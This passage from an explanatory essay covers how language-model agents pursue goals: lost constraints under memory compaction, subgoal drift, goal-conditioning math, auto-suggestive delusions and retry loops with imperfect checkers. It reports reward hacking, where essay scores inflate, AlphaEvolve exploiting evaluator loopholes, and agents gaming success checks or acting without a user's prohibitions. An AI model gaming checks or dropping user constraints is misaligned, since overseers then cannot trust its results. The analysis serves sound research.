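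The strict alternation is artificial, but retrieval can produce something like it. When a request is about investments, a program that fetches notes by their similarity to the request may fetch market reports but not the rule that limits what advice the agent may give. Perrier and Bennett also prove that adding retrieval can lower strong persistence, because long retrieved passages can push fixed instructions out of a limited context. OpenClaw has a simpler version of the problem because, by default, it cuts each instruction file to 20,000 characters when loading it. A rule in the missing part of a long AGENTS.md never reaches the model.

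Perrier and Bennett took no measurements and left the question of how often real agents lose a constraint this way to future work. Their definition counts a memory condition as active if the entry exists in the store, but their privacy example requires the program to have retrieved it. The example fits the mechanism better, since the model receives only what is in its context.

Even on that reading, an instruction must be in the context to guide the model, but being there doesn't guarantee that it will. Perrier and Bennett note that models use long contexts unevenly and may effectively ignore parts of them. Training or software can also substitute for a missing instruction. Post-training may have made the model cautious with private data even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and a program that disables the email tool prevents a leak regardless of what the model reads.

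### What summaries lose

When a history grows too long, many scaffolds replace its older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the program starts compacting at 750,000 tokens when the window is one million. It keeps recent messages word for word and has a model summarise the rest. The user can assign this job to a different, cheaper model, so that one model selects what the agent will remember and another acts. The full transcript stays on disk, but the acting model no longer receives it.

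A simple calculation shows how small losses can build up. Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy her mailbox and never to delete anything without asking. Suppose also that each summary keeps the second instruction with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, and that a lost instruction never returns. The probability that it survives $n$ summaries is $0.98^n$, so for 50 summaries

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

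After 35 summaries, the instruction is more likely to have been lost than kept. If the user had given five such instructions, the probability that all five would survive 50 summaries would be $0.98^{250}$, or about 0.006. For one instruction to have a 90% chance of surviving 50 summaries, each summary would have to keep it with a probability of about 0.998.

The figure of 0.98 is invented, and independence is a strong assumption because a summariser that has kept a rule ten times, under a clear heading, will probably keep it an eleventh time. With a million-token window, an agent would also have to process tens of millions of tokens to reach fifty summaries, though it would get there much sooner with a window a tenth of that size. The assumption that lost text stays lost is more realistic. After some failures, OpenClaw drops older messages that it has never summarised, and later summaries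 don't recover them because each one starts from where the last left off.

Developers also protect some kinds of text more than others. OpenClaw copies the user's active request into every summary, up to a length limit, so that it survives repeated compaction. In its default mode for new installations, the program checks each summary for pending requests and exact identifiers, and asks for a correction if any are missing. If the corrections fail, it stores the best summary it has and warns the user that quality has dropped. If the summariser times out, the program may continue without a new summary or a notice in the chat.

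The goal probably survives summaries better than the constraints do. Almost every entry in the mailbox agent's history concerns tidying the mailbox, so a summariser could infer the goal even if the original request were lost. But obeying a prohibition adds no events to the history, so a summariser couldn't recover it the same way. The likely failure is therefore an agent that pursues the goal as competently as before but without one of the user's constraints.

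*OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by OpenClaw maintainer VelvetShark, advises users to put lasting rules in files because instructions in the conversation do not survive compaction. The advice is sound because the program reloads the files from disk, so the rules do not depend on a summariser to preserve them. However, the claim about compaction is too sweeping if the program copies the active request forward. The guide adds that a prompt does not enforce anything, and that real safety needs permission checks and restrictions on tools.

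### The same model with two kinds of memory

A benchmark result from September 2026 shows how much memory can affect an agent's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's new flagship model in two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved the model's internal reasoning state between requests and compacted long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

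More thinking within each call does not seem to explain the gap. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. On the games it solved in both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. A natural explanation is that a player with only brief notes has to keep working out what it had already understood.

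OpenAI had made a similar claim for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the gain to retained reasoning and compaction. It gives the example of a game in which no frontier model got past the first level in the official harness, while Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own. OpenAI has an interest in reporting higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with its claim. Because the adapter changes both settings together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

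These scores measure competence. The benchmark set the same target in both harnesses, and the model presumably tried to reach it in both, so the results provide no evidence about which outcomes Astra would pursue if left to itself, or whether it would keep to a constraint through a long run. They do show that compaction need not ruin a long task. That is relevant to the calculation with 0.98, although remembering how a game works differs from remembering a prohibition.

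### When subgoals come back as instructions

Memory can also change a goal as it carries it from one session to the next. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to make her website load faster. The agent finds some large pictures and writes a plan to shrink them. At the end of the session it saves a note: "Current objective: get every picture below 50 kilobytes." The next session begins with this note in the context, but the owner's request is only in an old transcript that the program does not load. A predictor given this context will continue with more work on the pictures. The agent may shrink them until customers can't make out the products, even if a slow database caused the delay.

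Each step was a reasonable continuation of the text in front of the model. The weights did not change, and the model never decided to abandon the owner's request. The subgoal $g'$ started as part of an output, $y_t$, entered the memory, and then served as the goal text, $g$. One can check for this change by solving the original problem another way. If the owner moves the site to a faster server, an agent still pursuing speed can stop, but an agent pursuing the saved objective will keep compressing.

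OpenClaw's template for AGENTS.md tells the agent to record the user's stable preferences in USER.md as commands beginning with words such as "Always" or "Never", and to leave out dates and status. Every few days, a scheduled job has the agent review its daily notes and move lasting items into the permanent files. This keeps the instructions short and consistent. But if the agent mistakes a passing remark for a settled preference, this format makes the resulting line look just like an order from the user, and the agent will have little reason to question it in later sessions.

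The simplest defence is to keep showing the model the original goal, as BabyAGI did. The June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Goal* describes a stronger defence, which stores one objective per session outside the model's files. The model can read the objective and mark it as complete or blocked, but it cannot silently pause, clear or replace it. OpenClaw says this is meant to keep the agent from "quietly moving the target". This protects only the stored objective, not the agent's other notes. Because the model reads the objective by calling a tool, the goal may also be, in Perrier and Bennett's terms, stored but inactive when the agent acts.

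Claude Code's /goal command holds an agent to a goal without relying on the model to remember it, but only for one session. A Stop hook also runs after every turn. According to Anthropic, it is stored in a settings file, applies to every session within its scope and can run an ordinary script. For the shop, the script could measure the site's loading time and send the agent back to work while the site is too slow. Shrinking the pictures would then no longer count as success by itself. But the script would test only the loading time, so an agent that reached the target by removing the pictures would pass.

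## How predicting successful behaviour becomes choosing it

The agent loop turns text into actions and memory keeps the goal in the context, but a likely continuation may still be an action that doesn't work. People record a lot of mediocre work, and a predictor that matched its corpus would reproduce it at the same rate. One remedy is goal-conditioning, in which the program uses the predictor to get the probability of each action given that the episode ends in success, then samples an action from those probabilities and carries it out.

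### Bayes' rule

Write $s$ for the situation, which for an agent is everything in its context, and $a$ for an action. We can split the probability that someone takes action $a$ and then succeeds in two ways:

$$p(a, \text{success} \mid s) = p(\text{success} \mid s, a)\, p(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s, \text{success})\, p(\text{success} \mid s)$$

Dividing by $p(\text{success} \mid s)$ gives Bayes' rule, and since that term is the same for every action,

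$$p(a \mid s, \text{success}) \propto p(\text{success} \mid s, a)\, p(a \mid s)$$

The first factor on the right is how often the action leads to success. The second is how often people take the action. I'll call this habit, although it covers anything that makes an action common in the data.

Suppose a corpus records how engineers dealt with a crashed server. Of these engineers, 90% restarted it, which fixed the problem 10% of the time, and 10% read the error log first, which led to a fix 90% of the time. An agent that imitated the engineers in these proportions would succeed 18% of the time. An agent that conditions on success weights each action by how often the engineers took it multiplied by how often it worked. Restarting gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and reading the log gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the agent picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Always reading the log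 would succeed 90% of the time. The example is adapted from *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022), where the worse action is also just common enough in the data to cancel the better action's advantage.

The agent's preference for a working server comes from the condition, so the predictor doesn't need one. The predictor supplies knowledge of which events tend to follow which. If the program conditioned the same predictor on failure, the weights would be 0.81 and 0.01, and the agent would restart the server 99% of the time.

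### Control as inference

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already worked out how to treat decisions as a kind of prediction, under the name control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each time step a yes-or-no variable $O_t$ that marks the step as optimal, with

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t))$$

where $r$ is the reward, which has to be zero or negative for this to be a probability. If we condition on every step being optimal, each possible course of events gets a probability proportional to its likelihood in the environment times the exponential of its total reward. When actions have fixed results, the most probable course of events is the one with the highest reward, so inference does the job of planning.

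Levine assumes that all actions are equally common beforehand, and notes that one can fold any other habits into the reward. Taking logarithms of the rule above shows what this means for a language model:

$$\log p(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \log p(\text{success} \mid s, a) + \log p(a \mid s) + \text{constant}$$

The second term acts like an extra reward for doing what people usually do, so even a perfectly conditioned predictor favours ordinary behaviour as well as success.

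This kind of inference favours risky actions when results are random. Suppose one action always gives a reward of −1, and another gives 0 or −10 with equal chances. The gamble is worse on average, at −5. But its weight is about 0.50, because the lucky outcome contributes 0.5 × 1 and the unlucky one almost nothing, while the safe action's weight is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. An agent with no prior habit would gamble 58% of the time. Conditioning on a good result makes good luck more probable as well as good choices, but an agent can reproduce only the choices. Levine deals with this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and adjusting only the agent's action probabilities.

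### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built an agent directly on goal-conditioning, using the same type of network as GPT. They trained it on recorded games, each written as a sequence

$$(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots)$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the total reward that the player went on to collect from step $t$. The network learned to predict each action from what came before it, including this number. To make the network act, a short program writes in a high target for $\hat{R}_1$, carries out the predicted action, subtracts any reward received from the target, and repeats.

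Their simplest demonstration uses a maze-like graph in which each step before the goal carries a one-point penalty. They trained the network only on random walks, with no expert examples. When they conditioned it on the highest possible return, it produced shortest paths.

They also trained it on four Atari games using 1% of a large set of recorded play, with scores scaled so that a professional gamer gets 100. On Breakout it averaged 267.5, compared with 138.9 for the same architecture trained without the return numbers. On Qbert it scored 15.4, slightly below the 17.3 without return numbers and far below the 104.2 of a conventional reinforcement learning method. Conditioning on returns can therefore help a lot, but it didn't help in every game.

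Most of these tasks have little randomness, which hides the problem with luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, constructed a gambling task with three equally common actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Of the recorded episodes that paid exactly 1, a third came from this gamble, so an agent that copies those episodes averages

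$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1) \approx -0.17$$

More data would not help, because gamblers in the records did win. The Decision Transformer that Paster and colleagues trained averaged −0.02 at best, whereas always taking the safe action scores 1.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the chance of success. The gambling task is consistent with this result because the guarantee covers only the event one conditions on, and the chance of receiving exactly 1 rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The agent gets better at the stated target while losing money, which is a familiar problem with badly specified goals.

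Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the method finds the best policy (rule for choosing actions) if actions have fixed results, the target is the best achievable return, and that return occurs in the data. They also show that the method can't in general combine the good first half of one recorded episode with the good second half of another, which conventional methods can do.

### Prompts that describe an expert

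Chen and colleagues describe the target return as "acting as a prompt for generation", and one can also read a prompt as a kind of target. A prompt that attributes the next answer to a careful professor shifts the predictor towards what careful professors write. The "Professor Smith" prompt that made answers on TruthfulQA more truthful presumably worked this way.

The analogy is loose, mainly because the two kinds of training data differ. Every game the Decision Transformer learned from was labelled with its true return, computed after the game ended, but ordinary web text has no such label. An author may claim on a web page to be a world-class programmer, but people who say this are not reliably good programmers. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) points to successful attempts to close this gap by pre-training language models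 on text with reward signals attached, so that a user can then condition on those signals.

A prompt about an expert also differs from the formula because it conditions on who is acting rather than on the outcome. A good surgeon sometimes loses a patient, so a realistic continuation of a story about one may include the death. A coding agent's goal line, such as "Fix the failing tests", is even further from the formula because it is a request and doesn't indicate that anyone fixed them. On the internet, many such requests are followed by a failed attempt or no reply. Today's agents respond with a serious attempt in large part because of post-training.

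I would use Bayes' rule as an exact account of the Decision Transformer and a rough guide to prompting. The flaws described next arise even in the exact case, where the predictor is perfect and every episode has a correct label.

### Auto-suggestive delusions

People often act on knowledge they do not write down. Douglas and colleagues illustrate how this affects a predictor with a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and always makes a profit. The records show only the trades and the profits. A predictor trained on them correctly learns that the trader buys and sells equally often and makes a profit each time.

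Now a program lets the predictor trade. It samples "buy" at random and appends the word to the context. In the records, the share always rose after "buy", so the predictor assigns a probability of 1 to a profit. The real probability is 1/2, because this time nobody looked at the share before choosing.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed this error and called it an auto-suggestive delusion. The predictor treats an action that it generated itself as evidence about facts it never observed. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, here whether the share will rise or fall. The predictor computes

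$$p(\text{profit} \mid \text{buy}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{profit} \mid \theta, \text{buy})\, p(\theta \mid \text{buy}) = 1$$

whereas the agent needs

$$p(\text{profit} \mid do(\text{buy})) = \sum_\theta p(\text{profit} \mid \theta, \text{buy})\, p(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The notation $do(\cdot)$, from the study of causation, marks an action that somebody imposed from outside. Such an action has effects but is not evidence about what came before it.

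Conditioning on profit does not help the simulated trader, because profit seems certain after either action and so the probabilities stay at one half each. The delusion also removes any reason to gather information. Traders who already know where the price is going never look it up, so a predictor trained on them will rarely look it up either.

Ortega and colleagues show how the error persists over many steps in a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model, which doesn't know, tries machine 3 and gets nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But a model that counts its own choice as evidence raises it to 33%, because an expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it is the best,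 while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't.

They ran both versions for twenty rounds, three times each. When the model counted its own actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it chose machine 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds and won five times. When the model learned only from the payouts, it tried several machines in all three runs and ended up mostly choosing the best one.

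A chosen goal can mislead in the same way. Ortega and colleagues argue that choosing a goal is an action, so conditioning on it can lead to false conclusions about hidden facts. For example, a predictor continuing the diary of a climber who reached the summit by noon will infer that the weather was good. An agent that plans a climb by conditioning on reaching the summit may make the same inference and leave its waterproofs behind, even though its choice of goal is no evidence about the weather.

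Douglas and colleagues describe a language model that cannot identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". When the model predicts the next token, its context already names Maxwell as the author. People who name a paper's author in writing usually know who it is, so the model becomes more confident in its guess and builds on it. This would explain at least some cases in which models stick to a claim they have made up.

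How much harm this does depends on what else the model observes. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations reveal most of the hidden facts. An agent writing a long report from memory gets no such observations, but a coding agent that runs the tests after each edit gets them all the time, and a failed test should outweigh its earlier claim that the bug is gone.

Their remedy is to train the model differently on its own actions. The model acts, then an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what he would have done in that position, and training moves the model towards the expert's choice. This requires an expert to be available during training. They describe the problem as open when only recordings of experts are available.

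### Predictor-policy incoherence

Douglas and colleagues identified another flaw, which appears even when the predictor sees everything the players saw. In their example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The best first card is a diamond.

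Train a predictor on people who choose at random. Of those who start with a diamond, only a quarter go on to choose two more, so a diamond leads to a win 1/4 of the time and a heart 1/2 of the time. Conditioning on success gives

$$p(\diamondsuit \mid \text{success}) = \frac{\frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The agent therefore opens with a heart, the worse card, two times out of three. The prediction is correct for random players, since two thirds of the winners opened with a heart. But it is wrong for the agent, because it assumes that the later cards will also be picked at random. If the agent opens with a diamond, conditioning on success makes it choose diamonds in both later rounds, because no other continuation wins, so it would win every such game.

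Predictor-policy incoherence makes an agent too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row. Suppose most programmers who start to rewrite a module from scratch give up halfway. A predictor trained on their records will favour a small patch, even if the agent built on it could finish the rewrite.

To measure the problem, write $\mathcal{G}(\pi)$ for the policy one gets by conditioning a policy $\pi$ on success. The incoherence of $\pi$ is

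$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_s D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(a \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. If $\kappa$ is zero, conditioning on success changes nothing, so the predictor's expectations about later moves fit the agent that will make them.

A larger model trained on the same records would have the same flaws, because the records make a heart look better or a purchase look safe.

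### Repeated conditioning and retraining

Training the predictor on its own games does help. The goal-conditioned agent plays, the developer keeps the games it won, and a new predictor learns from those. Each repetition turns the current policy $\pi_k$ into $\pi_{k+1} = \mathcal{G}(\pi_k)$, starting from the policy $\pi_0$ of the players in the original records. Douglas and colleagues state a theorem that these policies converge to an optimal one and the incoherence goes to zero.

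The theorem assumes a fixed, finite number of steps and a finite set of situations and actions. The reward is binary (an episode succeeds or fails), and the chance of success depends only on the last situation and action. The first policy must give every action a nonzero probability in every situation (full support). The theorem also assumes that each round of conditioning is exact, as though the developer had unlimited games to learn from.

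In the card game, random players win 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time. The first round of conditioning lowers the odds of a diamond against a heart to 1:2, but it also makes players choose every later card correctly once they have played a diamond. From then on, a diamond always wins and a heart wins half the time, so each further round doubles the odds of a diamond.

| Policy | Odds of opening with a diamond against a heart | Chance of reward |
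|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ (random play) | 1:1 | 3/8 |
| $\pi_1$ | 1:2 | 2/3 |
| $\pi_2$ | 1:1 | 3/4 |
| $\pi_3$ | 2:1 | 5/6 |
| $\pi_4$ | 4:1 | 9/10 |

The choice of opening card gets worse before it gets better, although the chance of reward rises with every iteration. By $\pi_{10}$ the odds are 256:1 and the agent wins 99.8% of its games. That predictor also no longer needs the condition, because the preference the condition originally supplied is now in its weights. If it predicted only the usual first card in the games it learned from, it would predict a diamond almost every time.

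The published proof mistakenly describes the final policy as one that only chooses cards from the best sequence, which would mean always choosing a diamond after an opening heart. But the two cards are equally good at that point, and repeated conditioning leaves them equally likely. The mistake doesn't matter in the card game, because the agent eventually stops opening with a heart.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives better support for convergence. Brun and Sun do not cite the 2024 theorem and write that nobody had rigorously derived convergence, though they credit Štrupl and colleagues with a closely related result. Their proof covers a wider class of problems, including ones with no fixed end and with rewards along the way. It also drops the assumption of full support. The policies then converge on the best performance possible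 using only actions the first policy sometimes took, because an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A language model gives almost any text some probability, but a realistic sample still won't include an action that the model would take once in a billion runs.

Convergence can also be very slow. Russo considers a choice between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Starting from even odds, one round of conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. It takes about 110 rounds to reach odds of 9:1 in favour of the better action. He proves that, in general, a round raises the success rate to the extent that the choice of action affects success.

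The retraining has to include real results. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's own text is added to its training corpus, retraining on it will only confirm the delusions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the data are different. The essay that names Maxwell goes back into the corpus with its error uncorrected, whereas a game record shows whether the agent won, and a trading record made by the simulated trader would show a loss half the time.

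### The padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both flaws with small networks. In the padlock game, a player opens a lock by setting 15 switches to a secret code, flipping one per turn. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random each time. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code and so never had to try again. A predictor can learn the first ten positions from these games, but not the last five.

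After this training, the network wrongly predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. The delusion measure, which compares the network's probability of success with the correct one, was 1.386. That is the natural logarithm of 4, the value for complete certainty about something that happens a quarter of the time. Further training on games the network had played itself, with a failure label wherever the lock stayed shut, reduced the measure to 0.177.

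Retraining corrected what the network expected to happen but hardly improved its play. The network opened the lock in 16.3% of games before retraining and 17.1% after. An agent that flips each of the five unknown switches once passes through 6 of their 32 possible settings, or about 19%, so both versions may have been doing this and then stopping. A network trained only on random moves opened the lock in 0.05% of games, so nearly all of the retrained network's skill came from the expert games.

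They used tic-tac-toe to study incoherence. They trained a network of 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, with the winner marked in the text, and then conditioned it on victory against an opponent who moved at random. They recorded 10,000 of its games, trained it on them, and repeated both steps once. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5, and the figures are averages over four repetitions of the experiment.

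| Training | First player, conditioned on victory | First player, no condition | Incoherence, first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible games | 0.7125 | 0.5725 | 4.48 |
| After one round on its own games | 0.8225 | 0.725 | 4.0475 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.7675 | 4.625 |

The conditioned network improved, mostly in the first round. After two rounds, the network with no condition played better than the conditioned network had at the start, as we would expect from the card game.

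But the measured incoherence didn't fall consistently. It rose slightly when the network went first and fell somewhat, from 6.06 to 5.68, when it went second. Douglas and colleagues rightly point out that their theory predicts a decline only in the limit. Still, the experiment supports the claim that retraining improves play but gives little evidence about whether reduced incoherence was the reason. Extra training on winning games would probably help a network with or without this flaw.

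### Full language models

These are toy models, and Douglas and colleagues name full-scale language models as the next step. They suggest that incoherence might explain why such models need careful prompting to perform well, but they did not test this.

There is some indirect evidence that a sentence in an agent's own reasoning can act as strong evidence for what to do next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment where researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning and added a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed its second-choice move to be correct. When the agent's original preference had a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the inserted move. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A comparison with a neutral sentence of similar form showed that the content of the added sentence mattered much more than the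 extra text.

The effect is strikingly large, but the experiment doesn't test for delusions, because the researchers wrote the sentence and it claimed that a check had taken place. A direct test would use a task with a hidden answer and compare how a model responds to its own guess with how it responds to the same words from somebody who knew the answer. The toy results also don't establish how large either flaw is in a model with extensive post-training, which has already learned from many of its own attempts.

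Douglas and colleagues consider whether developers might keep the flaws on purpose. Developers could choose training data so that a powerful model simulates agents that are mistaken about what they can control, or that expect complicated plans to fail. This would limit what the agent attempts without making the predictor less knowledgeable. I doubt the limit would last long in practice, because it holds only while nobody trains the model on its own successes, and Russo describes fine-tuning on a model's best outputs as already a core part of post-training.

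## How retries, scores and feedback optimise without a goal in the model

A program can select for successful answers without changing the predictor's weights. It samples an answer and checks it. If the check fails, it discards the answer and samples again. Training the predictor on its own successes instead builds this preference into the weights.

### Retries with a reliable checker

Suppose a model writes patches for a bug, and each patch works 5% of the time, independently of the others. A checker passes every patch that works and no others. The chance that at least one of $n$ patches works is

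$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

For 60 patches, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$. The loop raises the success rate from 5% to about 95%. The model doesn't change between attempts, and its context doesn't have to mention the checker or the other attempts.

The patch the program keeps is a sample from the model's patches, conditional on passing. This is goal-conditioning again, but the program checks whether a patch passes by running it, whereas the Decision Transformer relied on a prediction.

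The loop has an effective goal. If the bug is harder and only 2% of patches work, the loop runs longer but usually still ends with a working patch. If someone swaps in a checker that passes only patches that crash the program, the same model and loop will produce patches that crash it.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests. An open model solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt was right for 56% of them, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. So the chance must have varied widely between issues, and for many it was probably close to zero.

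Independent retries can't do much about those issues. For any outcome with probability $p$ per attempt,

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

so $n$ attempts make the outcome at most $n$ times as likely. If a patch works once in a million attempts, 250 attempts find it about once in 4,000 runs.

### A checker that passes some failures

Suppose the checker passes every patch that works, but also 1% of those that don't, and the bug is hard enough that only 0.1% of patches work. Out of 100,000 patches, 100 work and pass. The other 99,900 don't fix the bug, but 999 of them pass anyway. About 91% of the 1,099 accepted patches are therefore wrong.

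More attempts make it more likely that the loop returns something, but they don't make an accepted patch any more likely to work. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed and $f$ the share of failures that the checker passes, then

$$p(\text{works} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s}{s + f(1-s)}$$

and the number of attempts does not appear. With the same 1% checker, about 1% of accepted patches are wrong when half of all attempts work, 16% when 5% work, and 50% when 1% work. A second check with independent errors would help a great deal, since it would pass only about 10 of the 999 bad patches. Running the same tests twice would catch none of them.

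Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this limits accuracy however much computing is used. They studied two sets of programming problems whose tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong, so no number of retries would let these models match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When these false positives were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

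The number is probably so low because problems differ in difficulty. The loop accepts answers to the easy problems within a few attempts, so the answers it accepts later come mostly from hard problems, where most answers are wrong.

The same pattern appears in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand. The automatic marks were too generous no matter how many solutions the model sampled, and the share of false positives was higher on harder problem sets.

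A loop like this optimises for the score. This improves performance on the task only where the checker is right, and the score diverges more from actual performance as tasks get harder.

### Feedback in the prompt

In the loops described so far, the prompt never includes the reason an answer failed. Many loops do add the checker's comments to the next prompt, which lets the model adapt to the checker without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when it raises the score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

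Pan, He and colleagues (2024) produced reward hacking with college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They took 23 essays by real applicants and had GPT-3.5 act as both judge and author for five rounds. In each round, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote the essay in response. The researchers also varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 chains of essays, and they repeated the experiment with GPT-4.

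Twenty-three hired readers with a background in the humanities scored the essays against the same rubric. Three readers scored each essay, and nobody read two from the same chain. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed far above the readers', and in the last round the readers' scores fell. The judge and the readers agreed well only on grammar and punctuation.

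GPT-3.5's inflated scores depended on what it had in its context, rather than on a general tendency to overrate its own writing. When Pan and colleagues had the same model score each essay without the conversation history, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

The gap also depended on whether author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When they did, the gap was obvious, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they didn't, it was no longer statistically significant. The judge saw at least one earlier round in every setting, so this result counts against the simplest explanation, which is that a predictor reading a record of revisions predicts a higher score for the next one. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that two copies of a model with the same context come to misread the rubric in the same ways. Each setting had only 23 essays, though, so there may still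 be a real gap when author and judge see different numbers of rounds.

GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now several generations old. Pan and colleagues thought that stronger models might be less prone to the problem. Experiments published in 2025 with a much stronger system suggest that whether they are depends on what the model faces.

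### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a system for discovering algorithms, and its goal is unusually easy to locate because the user writes it as a program. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the loop. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, Google's Gemini models write modified versions, the evaluator scores these, and the program stores them for later prompts. In the notation of *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), the target is

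$$p^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{p \in \mathcal{P}} V(p)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible programs and $V$ is the evaluator. The language model does not appear in this definition. A developer could replace Gemini with another model, or with random edits, and the target would stay the same, although the search might never get near it.

Keeping partial progress is far more powerful than retrying independently. One of AlphaEvolve's results on matrix multiplication took 15 changes to the code. Suppose, for illustration, that each change has a 5% chance of appearing in an attempt and raises the score when it does. Finding them one after another takes about 300 attempts on average. The probability of making all 15 changes in a single attempt would be $0.05^{15}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-20}$. The limit of $np$ still holds for each step, but every program the loop keeps changes the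 next prompt, and therefore the probabilities of the model's next outputs.

This works only if partial progress shows up in the score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it did best when the score was smooth enough to improve in small steps. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked faster and better than a count of touching pairs, presumably because it improved as cylinders came closer to touching.

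Google DeepMind reported that the system's results in 2025 included a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, fewer than the previous record, set in 1969, and a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in designing the company's next AI chips. These figures are the company's own, but outsiders can easily check the multiplication method.

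The prompt and the model's weights affect what the loop proposes, and the evaluator determines what it keeps. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), users write a problem statement, which goes into the prompt and helps convey their intent to the model. Georgiev and colleagues report that on one problem, finding the smallest set of points with a certain property, AlphaEvolve at first found only modest improvements on the trivial answer. When they kept the scoring the same but added to the prompt that a much smaller set was possible, it soon found better sets and eventually matched the best known size.

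In another of their experiments, the task was to place rectangular tiles on an $n \times n$ grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered cell, using as few tiles as possible. Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works for every $n$, but their evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 25 or 36. AlphaEvolve reached the optimum for perfect squares, while its results for other sizes were erratic. It was therefore reliable only on the sizes that were scored, but the other sizes may also be harder. Georgiev and colleagues had not yet tried scoring all sizes, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the scoring from that of difficulty.

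### Cheating the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up. For instance, some problems require a function that is positive everywhere. A program can check only a finite number of points, so a function that dips below zero between them still gets a full score.

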